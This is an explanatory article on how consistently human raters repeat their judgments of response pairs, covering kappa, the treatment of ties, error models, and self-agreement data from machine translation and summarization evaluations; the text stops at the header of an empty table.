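# How often human raters give the same answer when they judge the same pair of model responses twice

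## What it means to judge the same pair twice, and how agreement is calculated

Self-agreement is the rate at which one person gives the same judgment on seeing the same item again. Many papers call it intra-annotator agreement, intra-rater reliability or test-retest agreement. The item here is a pair of responses to the same input, which may be a prompt for a chat assistant, a sentence to translate or a document to summarize. For example, if a rater prefers answer A on Monday, then sees the same question and the same two answers on Thursday and prefers answer B, the two judgments disagree.

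People compare response pairs mainly to rank systems or to train them. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, describes pairwise human judgments as central to current evaluation, both on public leaderboards and in curated benchmarks, because automatic scores match human opinion poorly on open-ended tasks. Machine translation researchers have ranked systems this way for much longer. Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2013) gathered judgments for a yearly competition, reported in *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, from researchers who had entered systems and from paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each system's score was the share of its non-tied comparisons that it won.

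Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives every response a numerical score. In the standard form, given in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so if a rater prefers A on Monday and B on Thursday, the first judgment pushes A's score up relative to B's and the second pushes it down. A developer who collects only one of these judgments cannot tell that the rater might have given the other.

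### Self-agreement, inter-rater agreement and accuracy

Inter-rater agreement is the rate at which two people give the same judgment on the same item. When it is low, the raters may hold different views, or each rater's own answers may vary from one occasion to the next. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, illustrate this with a choice between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Some people take the $40 and others gamble, but the same person may also choose differently on two occasions, so some of the apparent difference between people may be inconsistency within each person.

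*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives the exact relation between disagreement among raters and a single rater's disagreement with themselves, for a question with two possible answers coded +1 and −1. Let μ be the average answer across all raters, and let τ measure the spread between raters that persists when they repeat the question. Two different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while one rater asked twice disagrees with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, a difference of τ/2. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, so μ is 0. If half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, τ is 1, different raters disagree half the time, and no rater changes their answer. If every rater tosses a coin, τ is 0 and both disagreement probabilities are one half. Inter-rater agreement is 50% in both cases, so only repeated judgments can distinguish them.

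Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, propose a grid that compares raters' agreement with themselves to their agreement with each other. High agreement of both kinds suggests a straightforward task. High self-agreement with low inter-rater agreement suggests settled but differing perspectives, and low agreement of both kinds suggests ambiguity, difficulty or careless work. They expect that raters will rarely agree with each other while contradicting themselves, except when there are systematic errors or a whole population's values shift. Their own experiment did not confirm that the grid can separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. They use "reliability" only for agreement between people and "stability" for agreement within one person, whereas other authors use "reliability" for both.

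Neither measure shows whether a rater's judgments are accurate. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that is perfectly consistent because it always reads two degrees too high. Similarly, a rater who always picks the longer answer would agree with themselves 100% of the time, whatever the answers contained. The chapter distinguishes random error, which averages out over many judgments, from systematic error, which does not. Repeating a judgment under the same conditions reveals only random error.

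### How strictly a study repeats the comparison

Studies that report self-agreement do not all show the rater the same thing twice. The designs below run from the strictest to the loosest.

| Label | What the rater sees the second time | What could change the answer, apart from a wavering rater |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | The same input and the same two texts, on the same sides | Nothing on the screen |
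| Identical repeat, order reversed | The same input and texts, with left and right swapped | A habit of favouring one side |
| Same pair, new set | The same input and texts, among different other candidates | The other candidates |
| One text scored twice | A single text, rated on its own | Drift in how the rater uses the scale |
| Similar prompts | A different prompt that resembles the first, with its own responses | Real differences between the prompts or the responses |

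Every rate below is marked with one of these labels. Scoring one text twice and comparing similar prompts are both indirect repeats. They are relevant, but no rater was given the same choice again.

Reversing the order of the responses on the repeat makes the test harder and exposes position bias. Suppose a rater picks whichever response is on the left for one pair in five and judges the rest consistently. If the order stays the same, the rater's self-agreement is 100%. If it is reversed, the rater picks the other response on those pairs, and self-agreement falls to 80%. The Stanford chapter recommends the swap because it makes a position-biased judge contradict itself.

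When raters rank several texts at once, a repeated pair comes back as part of a new set. In the 2013 translation evaluation, judges ranked five randomly chosen outputs for one sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking gives up to ten pairs. If two of the five outputs appear again later with three different ones, the rater has judged that pair twice, but a very good or very bad output in either set may have affected how the rater compared the two.

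Indirect repeats need more care. Researchers can turn scores for single texts into comparisons, as *BayesJudge* (2026) does with SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. Because no rater made these comparisons, they cannot show whether a rater would make the same choice again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the similar-prompts design to existing datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that relies on reward models. It takes pairs of prompts that exceed a threshold of similarity and checks whether one annotator's scores on them differ by 15 points or more. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by the people who held them, the median annotator had conflicting scores on more than half of such pairs. However, an annotator may have had good reason to score them differently, since both the prompts and the responses were different.

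Researchers can also plant repeats deliberately. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed each of eight annotators three earlier pairs again, with the order reversed and at least 12 other items in between. The annotators rated how similar two responses were, not which was better, so the study illustrates the method but provides little evidence about preference. It also included "catch" items, in which both sides held the same text. These test attention rather than self-agreement, because a rater can spot every catch item and still change an answer on a hard pair.

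Other repeats happen by chance. For Russian–English translation in 2013, software drew each set of five systems at random from 19, so any given pair had about a 6% chance of appearing in a set. A rater who met the same sentence again could therefore meet the same pair. These repeats add no expense, but the researcher can't control how many there are or how far apart they fall.

The remaining method is to invite raters back. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks before their second round, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used a gap of three days. A longer retest interval, the time between the two judgments, makes raters less likely to answer from memory, but it also leads some to drop out. Of the 30 people who began the first task for Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. Raters who stay may also be more careful than those who leave.

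### Percent agreement, directional agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of repeat judgments that match the first. The figure depends on what counts as a match. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, annotators rated overall similarity on a five-point scale and gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats, or 67%. All 24 second ratings were within one point of the first, so agreement would be 100% if ratings one point apart also counted as matches.

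On a graded preference scale, a rater can change their answer and still prefer the same text. If the options are "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better", a rater might choose "A much better" the first time and "A slightly better" the second. Directional agreement ignores the strength of the preference and measures only whether the rater favoured the same text both times.

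Some matches happen by luck. A rater who tossed a coin on Monday and again on Thursday would still match half the time. Kappa corrects for this. In the notation that the translation workshops use,

kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)),

where P(A) is the observed share of matches (the A stands for "agreement", not for answer A) and P(E) is the share that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Bojar and colleagues compute P(E) as the sum of the squared shares of "A better", "tie" and "B better". The squares arise because two independent judgments both come out as "tie" with a probability equal to the tie share multiplied by itself, and likewise for the other answers.

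Suppose raters answer "A better" 40% of the time, "tie" 20% and "B better" 40%. Then P(E), the agreement expected by chance, is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.36. If raters repeat their answer in 68% of cases, kappa is (0.68 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.32 / 0.64 = 0.50. The converted SummEval data in *BayesJudge* have similar shares, with 40.39% for A, 44.92% for B and 14.69% ties. With those shares, P(E) would be 0.39, and the same 68% would give a kappa of 0.48.

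If the study offers no tie option and the raters' choices split evenly between the two responses, P(E) rises to 0.50 and a self-agreement of 68% yields a kappa of 0.36. On a widely used verbal scale, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are "moderate" and values from 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair", so the label drops from "moderate" to "fair" even though the raters repeat their answers just as often. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

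The guide also distinguishes versions of kappa that papers often treat as the same. Cohen's original multiplies one rater's share of each answer by the other rater's share. The workshops square the pooled shares, as in the variant of Scott and Fleiss. For self-agreement, the "two raters" are one person's two passes, and the choice of version rarely matters much. If ties fell from 20% of answers on the first pass to 10% on the second, with the other answers split evenly each time, P(E) would be 0.380 with Cohen's method and 0.384 with pooling.

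Kappa becomes misleading when nearly every answer is the same. In an extreme example from *PairPref* (2026), one of two annotators accepted all 200 items in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. James calls this the kappa paradox. Preference data are seldom this lopsided, but the example shows why kappa is hard to interpret without the raw percentage and the share of each answer.

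### What ties do to the figure

The way ties are counted changes the agreement rate even when the judgments stay the same. Suppose 100 repeats fit the example above. The rater chose the same text twice in 60 repeats, called a tie twice in 8, called a tie only once in 24, and reversed the preference in 8. Half of the single ties came on the first occasion and half on the second. Choices within each group are split evenly between A and B.

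| Treatment of ties | Matches out of repeats counted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third answer | 68 of 100 | 68% |
| Only repeats that began with a preference count, and a later tie is a change | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| A tie merges with "B better", so the question is whether A is better | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Any repeat that contains a tie drops out | 60 of 68 | 88% |
| A tie agrees with anything | 92 of 100 | 92% |

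Dropping ties also raises kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, from 0.50 to 0.76. One reason is that ties are concentrated where the two systems are closely matched, according to Lee. Dropping them therefore removes many of the comparisons on which a rater is most likely to change their answer.

Withholding the tie option changes the judgments themselves. If raters settled every would-be tie by a coin toss, the 100 repeats would contain on average 60 matches from firm preferences, 12 from the 24 repeats with one tie and 4 from the 8 with two ties. Raw agreement would rise eight points to 76%, while kappa would barely change, at 0.52, so the correction for chance works as intended in this case.

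Published comparisons between judges show gaps of similar size. In *MindTailor* (2026), two AI judges gave the same label in 66% of cases when "tie" was a possible label, and in 82% after excluding items that either judge had called a tie. The paper also cites earlier figures from Zheng and colleagues for pairs of humans, who agreed in about 63% of cases with ties and 81% without. Counting a tie as agreement with any label had a larger effect in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), where it raised the agreement of two AI judges on one comparison from 30.5% to 86.5%. These figures measure agreement between judges, but agreement between one rater's two passes is calculated the same way.

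"Directional agreement" can be calculated by more than one rule. *MindTailor* calculates it only on items that neither judge called a tie. The three-day chat retest repeated only pairs on which the rater had preferred one response the first time, so a tie the second time counted as a disagreement. On the 100 invented repeats, the *MindTailor* rule would give 88% agreement and the retest's rule 75%.

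### From a rate of agreement to a rate of error

A self-agreement of 68% does not mean that 32% of judgments are mistakes. The simplest model of the link assumes two possible answers and a rater who has a settled one. On each occasion the rater gives the settled answer with probability p and the other answer with probability 1 − p, and the occasions are independent. The two judgments match if the rater gives the settled answer twice, with probability p × p, or slips twice, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Hence

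self-agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

A rater who gives their settled answer with probability p = 0.8 on each occasion has a self-agreement rate of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. In 100 repeats, such a rater gives the settled answer both times in 64, slips both times in 4 and changes answer in 32. The rate of change is higher than the 20% chance of a slip on each judgment because a slip on either occasion alone breaks the match. A self-agreement rate of S implies p = (1 + √(2S − 1)) / 2, so a rate of 82% implies p = 0.9 and a rate of 90.5% implies p = 0.95. A rate of 50% implies that the rater is choosing at random, and the model has no solution below 50%.

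The model comes from research on choices between gambles. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) traces it to a 1971 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. In that research, an error can be a lapse of attention, a misreading, a failure of memory or pressing the wrong button. Birnbaum's version also allows people to differ in their true preferences. The rate of self-agreement depends only on the error rate, not on how many people truly prefer B.

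When raters sometimes slip, it takes more judgments to tell which of two systems they prefer. Suppose 60% of settled preferences favour system B, but raters give their settled answer only 80% of the time. B then wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the comparisons, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6. By Lee's rule of thumb, detecting a lead of δ takes about 2.63/δ² judgments. That is about 263 judgments from raters who never slip (δ = 0.10) and 731 from these raters (δ = 0.06).

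The model depends on the strong assumptions that errors are independent, the error rate is constant and below one half, and the settled answer is the same on both occasions. If errors are equally likely in both directions, changes from A to B should be about as common as changes from B to A, which can be checked. In Birnbaum's invented table of 100 repeats, 25 change one way and 5 the other, and a standard statistical test decisively rejects the model.

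A constant error rate is unlikely for response pairs, because the responses in some pairs differ obviously and those in others hardly at all. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses a more general description, in which each rater has a separate probability of choosing B for each item. The common assumption that raters hold stable preferences is then the special case in which every such probability is 0 or 1. Suppose a rater always gives the same answer on 36% of pairs and is equally likely to choose either response on the other 64%. Self-agreement is again 0.36 + 0.32 = 68%, but the rater's average chance of giving the favoured answer is now 0.68. If the two judgments are independent, a self-agreement of 68% is compatible with any average from 0.68 to 0.80, and the simple formula gives the highest of these values.

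The formula assumes that a rater's two judgments are independent, which isn't true when the rater recognizes the pair and repeats the earlier answer. If raters copied 24% of their first answers, a p of only 0.7 would be enough to produce 68% agreement. Mistakes and biases can also carry over without any memory of the answer. Someone who misunderstands a technical term on Monday will probably misunderstand it on Thursday, and a preference for long answers persists too. In each case, the two judgments match more often than they would if the errors were independent, so the formula overestimates the rater's reliability.

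Real changes of mind have the opposite effect. Birnbaum cites people who reversed their preferences on 20 out of 20 gambles between blocks of trials, which random slips are very unlikely to produce. In *Testing Transitivity*, another study of risky choices, 21 of 22 participants tended to reverse more preferences when the sessions were further apart. If a rater's settled answer changes between sessions, the formula counts the change as error. A rater with p = 0.9 whose settled answer changed on 22% of pairs would also show a self-agreement of 68%.

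## Translation: the longest published record of self-agreement

The longest series of self-agreement rates comes from the translation competition described above, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which became the Conference on Machine Translation in 2016. Its organizers were already measuring self-agreement in 2007, and they published a rate for every year from 2008 to 2016. All of these rates come from tasks in which a judge ranks several translations of the same sentence.

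The organizers turned to ranking because scoring had worked poorly. In 2007 judges also scored each translation on its own for fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning it preserves). *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reports that two judges gave the same sentence the same score less than 40% of the time, and that scoring a sentence took 26 seconds on average, compared with 18 for ranking.

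### The ranking task and its repeats

A judge saw a source sentence, a human translation of it (the reference) and usually five anonymous machine translations in random order. The judge ranked the machine translations from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and software split each ranking into pairs. For example, ranks of 3, 3, 4, 3 and 1 for systems A to E give ten pairs, seven with a winner and three ties, because A, B and D share a rank. A pair ranked first and second counts the same as a pair ranked first and fifth. In the agreement figures, a tie is a third possible answer, alongside a win for either translation.

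The method of showing pairs to the same judge again changed over the years. In 2008, each judge saw one item in ten twice. Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2010), in *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, gave judges batches of 20 screens with three rankings on each. Two screens in each batch were copies of earlier ones, with the same five outputs for each sentence, which gave up to 60 repeated pairs per batch. Nine other screens drew on a pool of 60 sentences, so a judge could also see a sentence again with a different selection of outputs.

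Lopez (2012) lists planted repeats among the workshop's regular procedures, and the organizers still used them in 2012. The figures for 2013 to 2016 cover any pair that the same judge ranked more than once. Software drew the outputs at random each time, so most of these pairs belong under "same pair, new set".

### Self-agreement by year and language pair

For 2008 and 2009 the organizers published only overall kappas, 0.537 and 0.561. Later years have a kappa for each language pair. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) calculated the 2010 figures in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*. The figures for 2011 to 2013 come from Bojar and colleagues' report on the 2013 competition, for which they recalculated the 2011 and 2012 figures. In the table, "Czech–English" means translation from Czech into English, and a dash means there is no figure for that pair and year.

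| Language pair | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.620 | 0.601 | 0.390 | 0.290 | 0.448 | 0.584 | 0.438 |
| Czech–English | 0.700 | 0.597 | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.382 | 0.694 | 0.504 |
| English–German | 0.560 | 0.528 | 0.433 | 0.498 | 0.576 | 0.676 | 0.529 |
| German–English | 0.607 | 0.576 | 0.392 | 0.535 | 0.344 | 0.801 | 0.552 |
| English–Spanish | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.329 | 0.492 | — | — | — |
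| Spanish–English | 0.693 | 0.574 | 1.000 | 0.575 | — | — | — |
| English–French | 0.636 | 0.524 | 0.414 | 0.495 | 0.507 | 0.426 | — |
| French–English | 0.722 | 0.673 | 0.360 | 0.578 | 0.629 | 0.510 | — |
| English–Russian | — | — | — | 0.513 | 0.570 | 0.492 | 0.528 |
| Russian–English | — | — | — | 0.450 | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.552 |
| English–Hindi | — | — | — | — | 0.535 | — | — |
| Hindi–English | — | — | — | — | 0.605 | — | — |
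| English–Finnish | — | — | — | — | — | 0.697 | 0.617 |
| Finnish–English | — | — | — | — | — | 0.562 | 0.549 |
| English–Romanian | — | — | — | — | — | — | 0.552 |
| Romanian–English | — | — | — | — | — | — | 0.621 |
| English–Turkish | — | — | — | — | — | — | 0.352 |
| Turkish–English | — | — | — | — | — | — | 0.559 |
| Mean without Spanish | 0.641 | 0.583 | 0.407 | 0.479 | 0.522 | 0.595 | 0.529 |

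Most of the values are "moderate" on the usual verbal scale. The values range from 0.426 to 0.673 in 2011 and from 0.290 to 0.578 in 2013. In 2012, all but one are between 0.329 and 0.454.

The exception is the 1.000 for Spanish–English, which Bojar and colleagues attribute to very little data. The organizers originally calculated a kappa of 0.648 for that pair for 2012, with matches in 79% of repeats. A judge who repeats 79% of their answers would match on all five of five independent repeats nearly a third of the time, so a perfect score on a handful of pairs is unsurprising.

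The recalculation also changed other figures considerably. New annotation software had led the organizers to compute agreement slightly differently, and they applied the new method to the old judgments to make the years comparable. German–English for 2012 fell from 0.554 to 0.392 and French–English from 0.526 to 0.360, while English–Czech rose from 0.296 to 0.390. The underlying judgments were the same, yet these shifts are as large as many of the year-to-year changes in the table, so it would be rash to read much into a single cell.

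The earliest figures are slightly high compared with the later ones. Up to 2010 the organizers assumed that answers would match by chance one time in three, but from 2012 they estimated the chance rate from how often judges gave each answer. Some early comparisons also included the reference translation as if it were a system's output. These pairs were easy, because judges in 2010 ranked the reference at least as high as the other output about 96% of the time. Self-agreement that year was 75.5% (kappa 0.633) with these pairs, which the 2010 column appears to include, and 73.4% (0.601) without them.

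### How precise the figures are

The competitions gathered many judgments but few repeats. In 2016 the judges' rankings yielded 569,287 pairwise comparisons, counting results that the software copied across systems with identical outputs. Only 6,712 comparisons could be used to measure self-agreement, and judges gave the same answer in 4,519 of them, or 67%. English–Czech supplied 2,932 of the repeats, while Turkish–English supplied 63.

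If those 63 repeats were independent, the Turkish–English kappa of 0.559 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.17. But they are not independent, because several pairs come from the same ranking. If a judge ranks five translations, then on the repeat moves the top one to the bottom and keeps the others in order, four of the ten pairs disagree even though the judge changed their mind about only one translation. Conversely, a judge who remembers a single ranking and copies it produces ten matches.

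This doesn't push the average up or down, but it makes the average less certain. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs from one repeated ranking and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Two random sets of five that share three outputs give three repeated pairs. With m = 3 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the variance is 1.6 times larger, so the 63 Turkish–English repeats carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. The plausible range for kappa widens from 0.39–0.73 to 0.34–0.78. In the 2010 design, where all ten pairs were repeated together, the same ρ would make the variance 3.7 times larger.

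Some judges are more careful than others, so one judge's repeats may also resemble each other across sentences. None of the yearly tables gives a margin of error that accounts for either problem. A researcher could calculate one by resampling whole judges, with all their rankings, instead of single pairs.

### Self-agreement beside inter-rater agreement

Judges agreed with themselves more often than with each other every year. In 2013, kappas ranged from 0.168 to 0.299 between judges and from 0.290 to 0.578 for self-agreement. If chance agreement was 0.36, as in the earlier example with 20% ties, judges of English–Czech, the least consistent language pair that year, repeated their own answers about 55% of the time and matched another judge about 47% of the time. For French–English, the figures would be 73% and 54%.

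In 2013 the researchers were generally more consistent than the paid crowd workers. Vela and van Genabith (2015) reran the English–German task with translation students.

Raw percentages covering all language pairs are available for six of the years. The 2010 figures exclude comparisons with the reference, and the 2011 and 2012 figures come from the calculation used before the software changed.

| Year | One judge, asked twice | Two judges | One judge's disagreement as a share of two judges' |
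|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 69.1% | 57.8% | 73% |
| 2009 | 70.7% | 54.9% | 65% |
| 2010 | 73.4% | 62.6% | 71% |
| 2011 | 72.2% | 60.1% | 70% |
| 2012 | 67.1% | 56.8% | 76% |
| 2016 | 67.3% | 57.1% | 76% |

The last column applies the relation from the previous section, in which disagreement between two raters is a single rater's disagreement with themselves plus a part due to lasting differences between people. The relation also holds when a tie counts as a third answer. On these figures, between two thirds and three quarters of the disagreement between judges would remain if a single judge made all the judgments, and the rest comes from different tastes in translation.

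This estimate is rough because the pairs that one judge ranked twice and the pairs that two judges both ranked came from different sentences. If judges sometimes remembered an earlier ranking and copied it, they would appear to disagree with themselves less than they do, and the true share would be higher than this estimate.

In a few cases, judges agreed with each other more than with themselves. For German–English in 2014, the kappa was 0.344 for self-agreement and 0.368 between judges. If judges have stable tendencies and answer independently each time, self-agreement on a given set of items cannot be lower on average than agreement between judges. The reversal is more likely to come from too few repeats, or from harder sentences among the repeats, than from a real difference.

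### Early criticism of the ranking task

In their 2011 critique, Bojar and colleagues examined the 2010 judgments, mainly those for English–Czech. One of their objections was to setting chance agreement at one third. A judge who clicked at random would give two outputs the same rank in 5 of the 25 possible combinations, so a fifth of the answers would be ties and chance agreement would be 0.36. Actual judges tied 16.8% of pairs, which raises chance agreement to 0.374 and lowers the 2010 self-agreement kappa from 0.601 to 0.575. The correction is small for the group, but it matters more when comparing individuals, because a judge who calls most pairs a tie will often match their own earlier answers by chance.

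Sentence length was a bigger problem. Excluding comparisons with the reference, judges reached "moderate" agreement with each other only on source sentences of up to about ten words, but the median sentence had 20. A judge ranking five translations of a long sentence has to weigh many small errors, and may weigh them differently on another day. The critique recommended showing fewer outputs at once or cutting long sentences into shorter pieces.

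The 2008 competition had already tested something close to that second idea. Judges ranked translations of whole sentences and of highlighted phrases of no more than 15 words. In a separate task, they decided whether each phrase translation was acceptable. Self-agreement was 82.5% (kappa 0.737) for ranking phrases and 69.1% for ranking sentences. It was 92.8% (kappa 0.855) for the acceptability decisions, which are indirect repeats because judges assessed single texts twice. These figures exclude screens on which all the phrase translations were identical.

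However, the software chose phrases that it could match reliably with their translations, so the sample may have favoured easy ones. The systems also ranked differently on phrase judgments than on sentence rankings, with an average correlation of only 0.51. Judges were more consistent on phrases partly because they were answering a narrower question.

The critique's most striking example involves two systems that translated "It's not completely ideal" into exactly the same Czech words. One judge ranked both translations twice. The first time, the judge ranked the first system's translation 2 and the second system's 5. The second time, the judge ranked them 5 and 4, reversing the preference between two identical translations.

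To test whether ranking five outputs at once caused the low agreement, the critics had six people compare just two systems on 63 English–Czech sentences, with "both fine" and "both wrong" as extra options. All six chose the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. The two systems' main developers, judging without knowing which system was which, agreed on 56%. These figures measure agreement between raters, and nobody repeated the comparisons, but they suggest that many pairs are hard to separate even when a judge sees only two outputs.

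In 2015 the organizers merged outputs that differed only in capital letters, punctuation or spacing, so judges no longer had to choose between near-copies. Mean self-agreement rose from 0.522 to 0.595, which the organizers attributed to the merging and the shorter lists that sometimes resulted. In 2016 they merged only outputs with the same wording and punctuation, and the mean fell back to 0.529. This pattern fits their explanation, but self-agreement for French and Russian fell in 2015, in both directions of translation.

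### From rankings to scores out of 100

In 2016 the organizers tried direct assessment alongside ranking. The rater sees a single translation next to the reference and marks how well it expresses the reference's meaning on a sliding scale corresponding to 0 to 100. The designers hoped that a simpler task in one language would reduce the long-standing disagreement between judges. Direct assessment replaced ranking around 2017, and the series of self-agreement kappas for pairs ended.

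Organizers kept using repeats, but for quality control. By 2018 a standard batch of 100 translations included repeated items, deliberately damaged translations and human references for this purpose. A careful rater should give similar scores to the repeated items and lower scores to the damaged ones, so organizers can discard the work of raters who don't.

Screening of this kind makes sense when the goal is to rank systems, but it makes the remaining data overstate how consistent raters are. If half of 100 raters give matching scores on 80% of repeats and the other half on only 50%, the average is 65%. If the organizers then give each rater ten repeats and keep those who match on at least seven, about 53 raters pass. Their true average is 75%, because most of the less consistent raters have been removed.

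If the organizers now calculate self-agreement from the same ten repeats, they will find about 82%. The extra seven points are luck, because raters who happened to match more often than usual were more likely to pass. A second set of repeats, not used for selection, would bring the figure back to 75%, though it would still describe only the raters who passed. The organizers screened raters less strictly for the older rankings. In 2010 they dropped three judges, who had supplied less than 5% of the data, for agreeing too rarely with others, and in 2013 they rejected crowd workers who failed more than half of a set of clear-cut comparisons.

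How closely a rater's repeated scores for one translation match also doesn't, by itself, show how often the rater would change their preference between two translations. Suppose a rater's repeated scores for any translation have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the rater scores translation A 5 points higher than translation B on average, A comes out ahead 64% of the time, and two separate rounds of scoring favour the same translation only 54% of the time. If the average gap is 30 points and the standard deviation is still 10, the two rounds favour the same translation 97% of the time.

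A 2018 variant of direct assessment partly returned to comparison by putting every system's translation of a sentence in the same rater's batch, so researchers could derive that rater's preferences from the scores. But raters who saw many versions of one sentence might start scoring them against each other, which direct assessment was supposed to avoid.

### Error marking and side-by-side comparison

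In newer protocols, raters highlight the errors in a translation and say how serious each one is, or compare two translations side by side. There is no known self-agreement rate from 2024 to 2026 for repeated side-by-side comparisons that could extend the WMT series.

Repeating an error-marking task would fill the gap only if the study also reported how often raters agreed with themselves on which translation was better. A rater could highlight different words the second time and still reach the same total for each translation as before. One extra minor error marked in translation A could also turn a tie into a preference for B, even if nearly all the markings matched.

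The old kappas are a doubtful guide to what such a study would find. Comparing two translations is simpler than ranking five, which should make raters more consistent. But the best systems now make far fewer obvious errors than those of 2016, and close pairs are harder to judge. Close pairs may have lowered self-agreement in the 2016 competition, where the Czech tasks included a group of systems with very similar quality. Self-agreement for Czech–English dropped from 0.694 to 0.504, and agreement between judges dropped from 0.458 to 0.244. The organizers named the similar systems and the larger number of judges as causes of the lower agreement between judges.

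## Summarization: identical summaries scored twice, and comparisons that were not repeated

There is no known self-agreement rate for repeated pairs of summaries, and most of the evidence on summarization is indirect. At evaluation conferences, assessors sometimes scored the same text twice, each time on its own, but nobody asked them to compare the same two summaries twice. Researchers who collected choices between summaries to train language models checked those choices by asking other people.

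*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) cites work from 1961 for the observation that one person can pick different sentences for a summary at different times. Counts of inconsistent scores are available from 2001, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly competition.

### The same sentence with different scores

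The assessors in 2001 were retired information analysts, who had also written a model summary for each document or set of documents. To score a system's summary, an assessor took each unit of the model summary in turn, marked any sentences in the system's summary that shared its content, and recorded whether they expressed all, most, some, hardly any or none of it. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, Lin and Hovy (2002) converted these answers to 1, ¾, ½, ¼ and 0 and averaged them over the units of the model summary. If a model summary has four units, changing one answer from "some" to "most" raises the score by about 6 points out of 100.

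Most systems at the time built summaries by copying sentences from the source, so the same sentence often appeared in several summaries. An assessor could therefore score the same sentence against the same model unit two or more times, and nothing in the procedure prevented the scores from differing. For summaries of single documents, Lin and Hovy found conflicting scores in 1,076 of 5,921 judgments (18%), including 143 with three different scores. For summaries of several documents, they found conflicts in 528 of 6,963 judgments (7.6%), including 27 with three different scores.

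These percentages understate the rate of self-disagreement, because the totals include sentences that appeared in only one summary and so had no second score to conflict with. Suppose an assessor makes 100 judgments, 40 of them on sentences that appear more than once, and 18 of those 40 involve a conflict. The conflicts are then 18% of all judgments but 45% of those that could have conflicted. Lin and Hovy do not give the number of repeated sentences, so readers cannot calculate the rate of self-disagreement from their report.

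The percentage of sentences with conflicting scores also depends on how many times each sentence was copied. An assessor who gives an unusual score one time in 20 will have conflicting scores for about 10% of sentences seen twice and 23% of sentences seen five times. Copied sentences recurred most often in the single-document task, which may be enough to explain its higher percentage. The two percentages therefore don't show that assessors were more consistent when they judged summaries of several documents.

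To see how much the conflicts could affect the results, Lin and Hovy calculated each system's score once with the highest of any conflicting scores and once with the lowest. One single-document system's score ranged from 33.0 to 36.3. That task had 14 entrants, including two humans and a simple baseline. The ranges overlapped for 32 of the 91 pairs of entrants, so the conflicts left the order within those pairs uncertain. In the multi-document task, only 7 of 120 pairs overlapped.

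This is a worst case, because reversing two systems may require every conflict to be settled in favour of one and against the other. Even so, Lin and Hovy found that changes in rank stayed local. With a small margin of error allowed, the 16 multi-document entrants fell into seven groups, and no entrant left its group. Lin and Hovy counted 162 possible rankings, apparently by multiplying the sizes of the groups. Counting every possible order within each group would give 2,592.

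Their recommendations included collecting more than one evaluation of each summary and making sure each unit has a single rating. A single rating would treat all systems equally, but it would also hide the inconsistency. If an assessor's first score was a mistake, every summary containing that sentence would receive the same mistaken score.

### Identical summaries from two versions of one system

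A later competition, the Text Analysis Conference, provided a cleaner test. Teams could submit more than one run, usually two, and often used them to try different settings of the same system. When the settings were similar, both runs sometimes produced identical summaries. One assessor scored all the summaries for a topic in random order, so the two copies were usually separated by some of the 40 to 50 other summaries.

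*Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation* (Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues, 2012) used these accidental duplicates to measure self-agreement. Each year from 2008 to 2011 had between 230 pairs (in 2009) and 430 (in 2011), or roughly 30 to 60 per assessor. As in 2001, assessors scored the same text twice, but here the whole summary was the same and every duplicate counted, whether or not the scores conflicted.

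Assessors scored summaries for readability and responsiveness (how well a summary met the request for information). They also marked the summaries' content for the pyramid score, explained below. Owczarzak and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On a numerical scale, large gaps between two scores lower it more than small ones.

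The 2011 figures, from about 60 duplicates per assessor, were as follows.

| Assessor | Readability | Responsiveness | Pyramid score |
|---|---|---|---|
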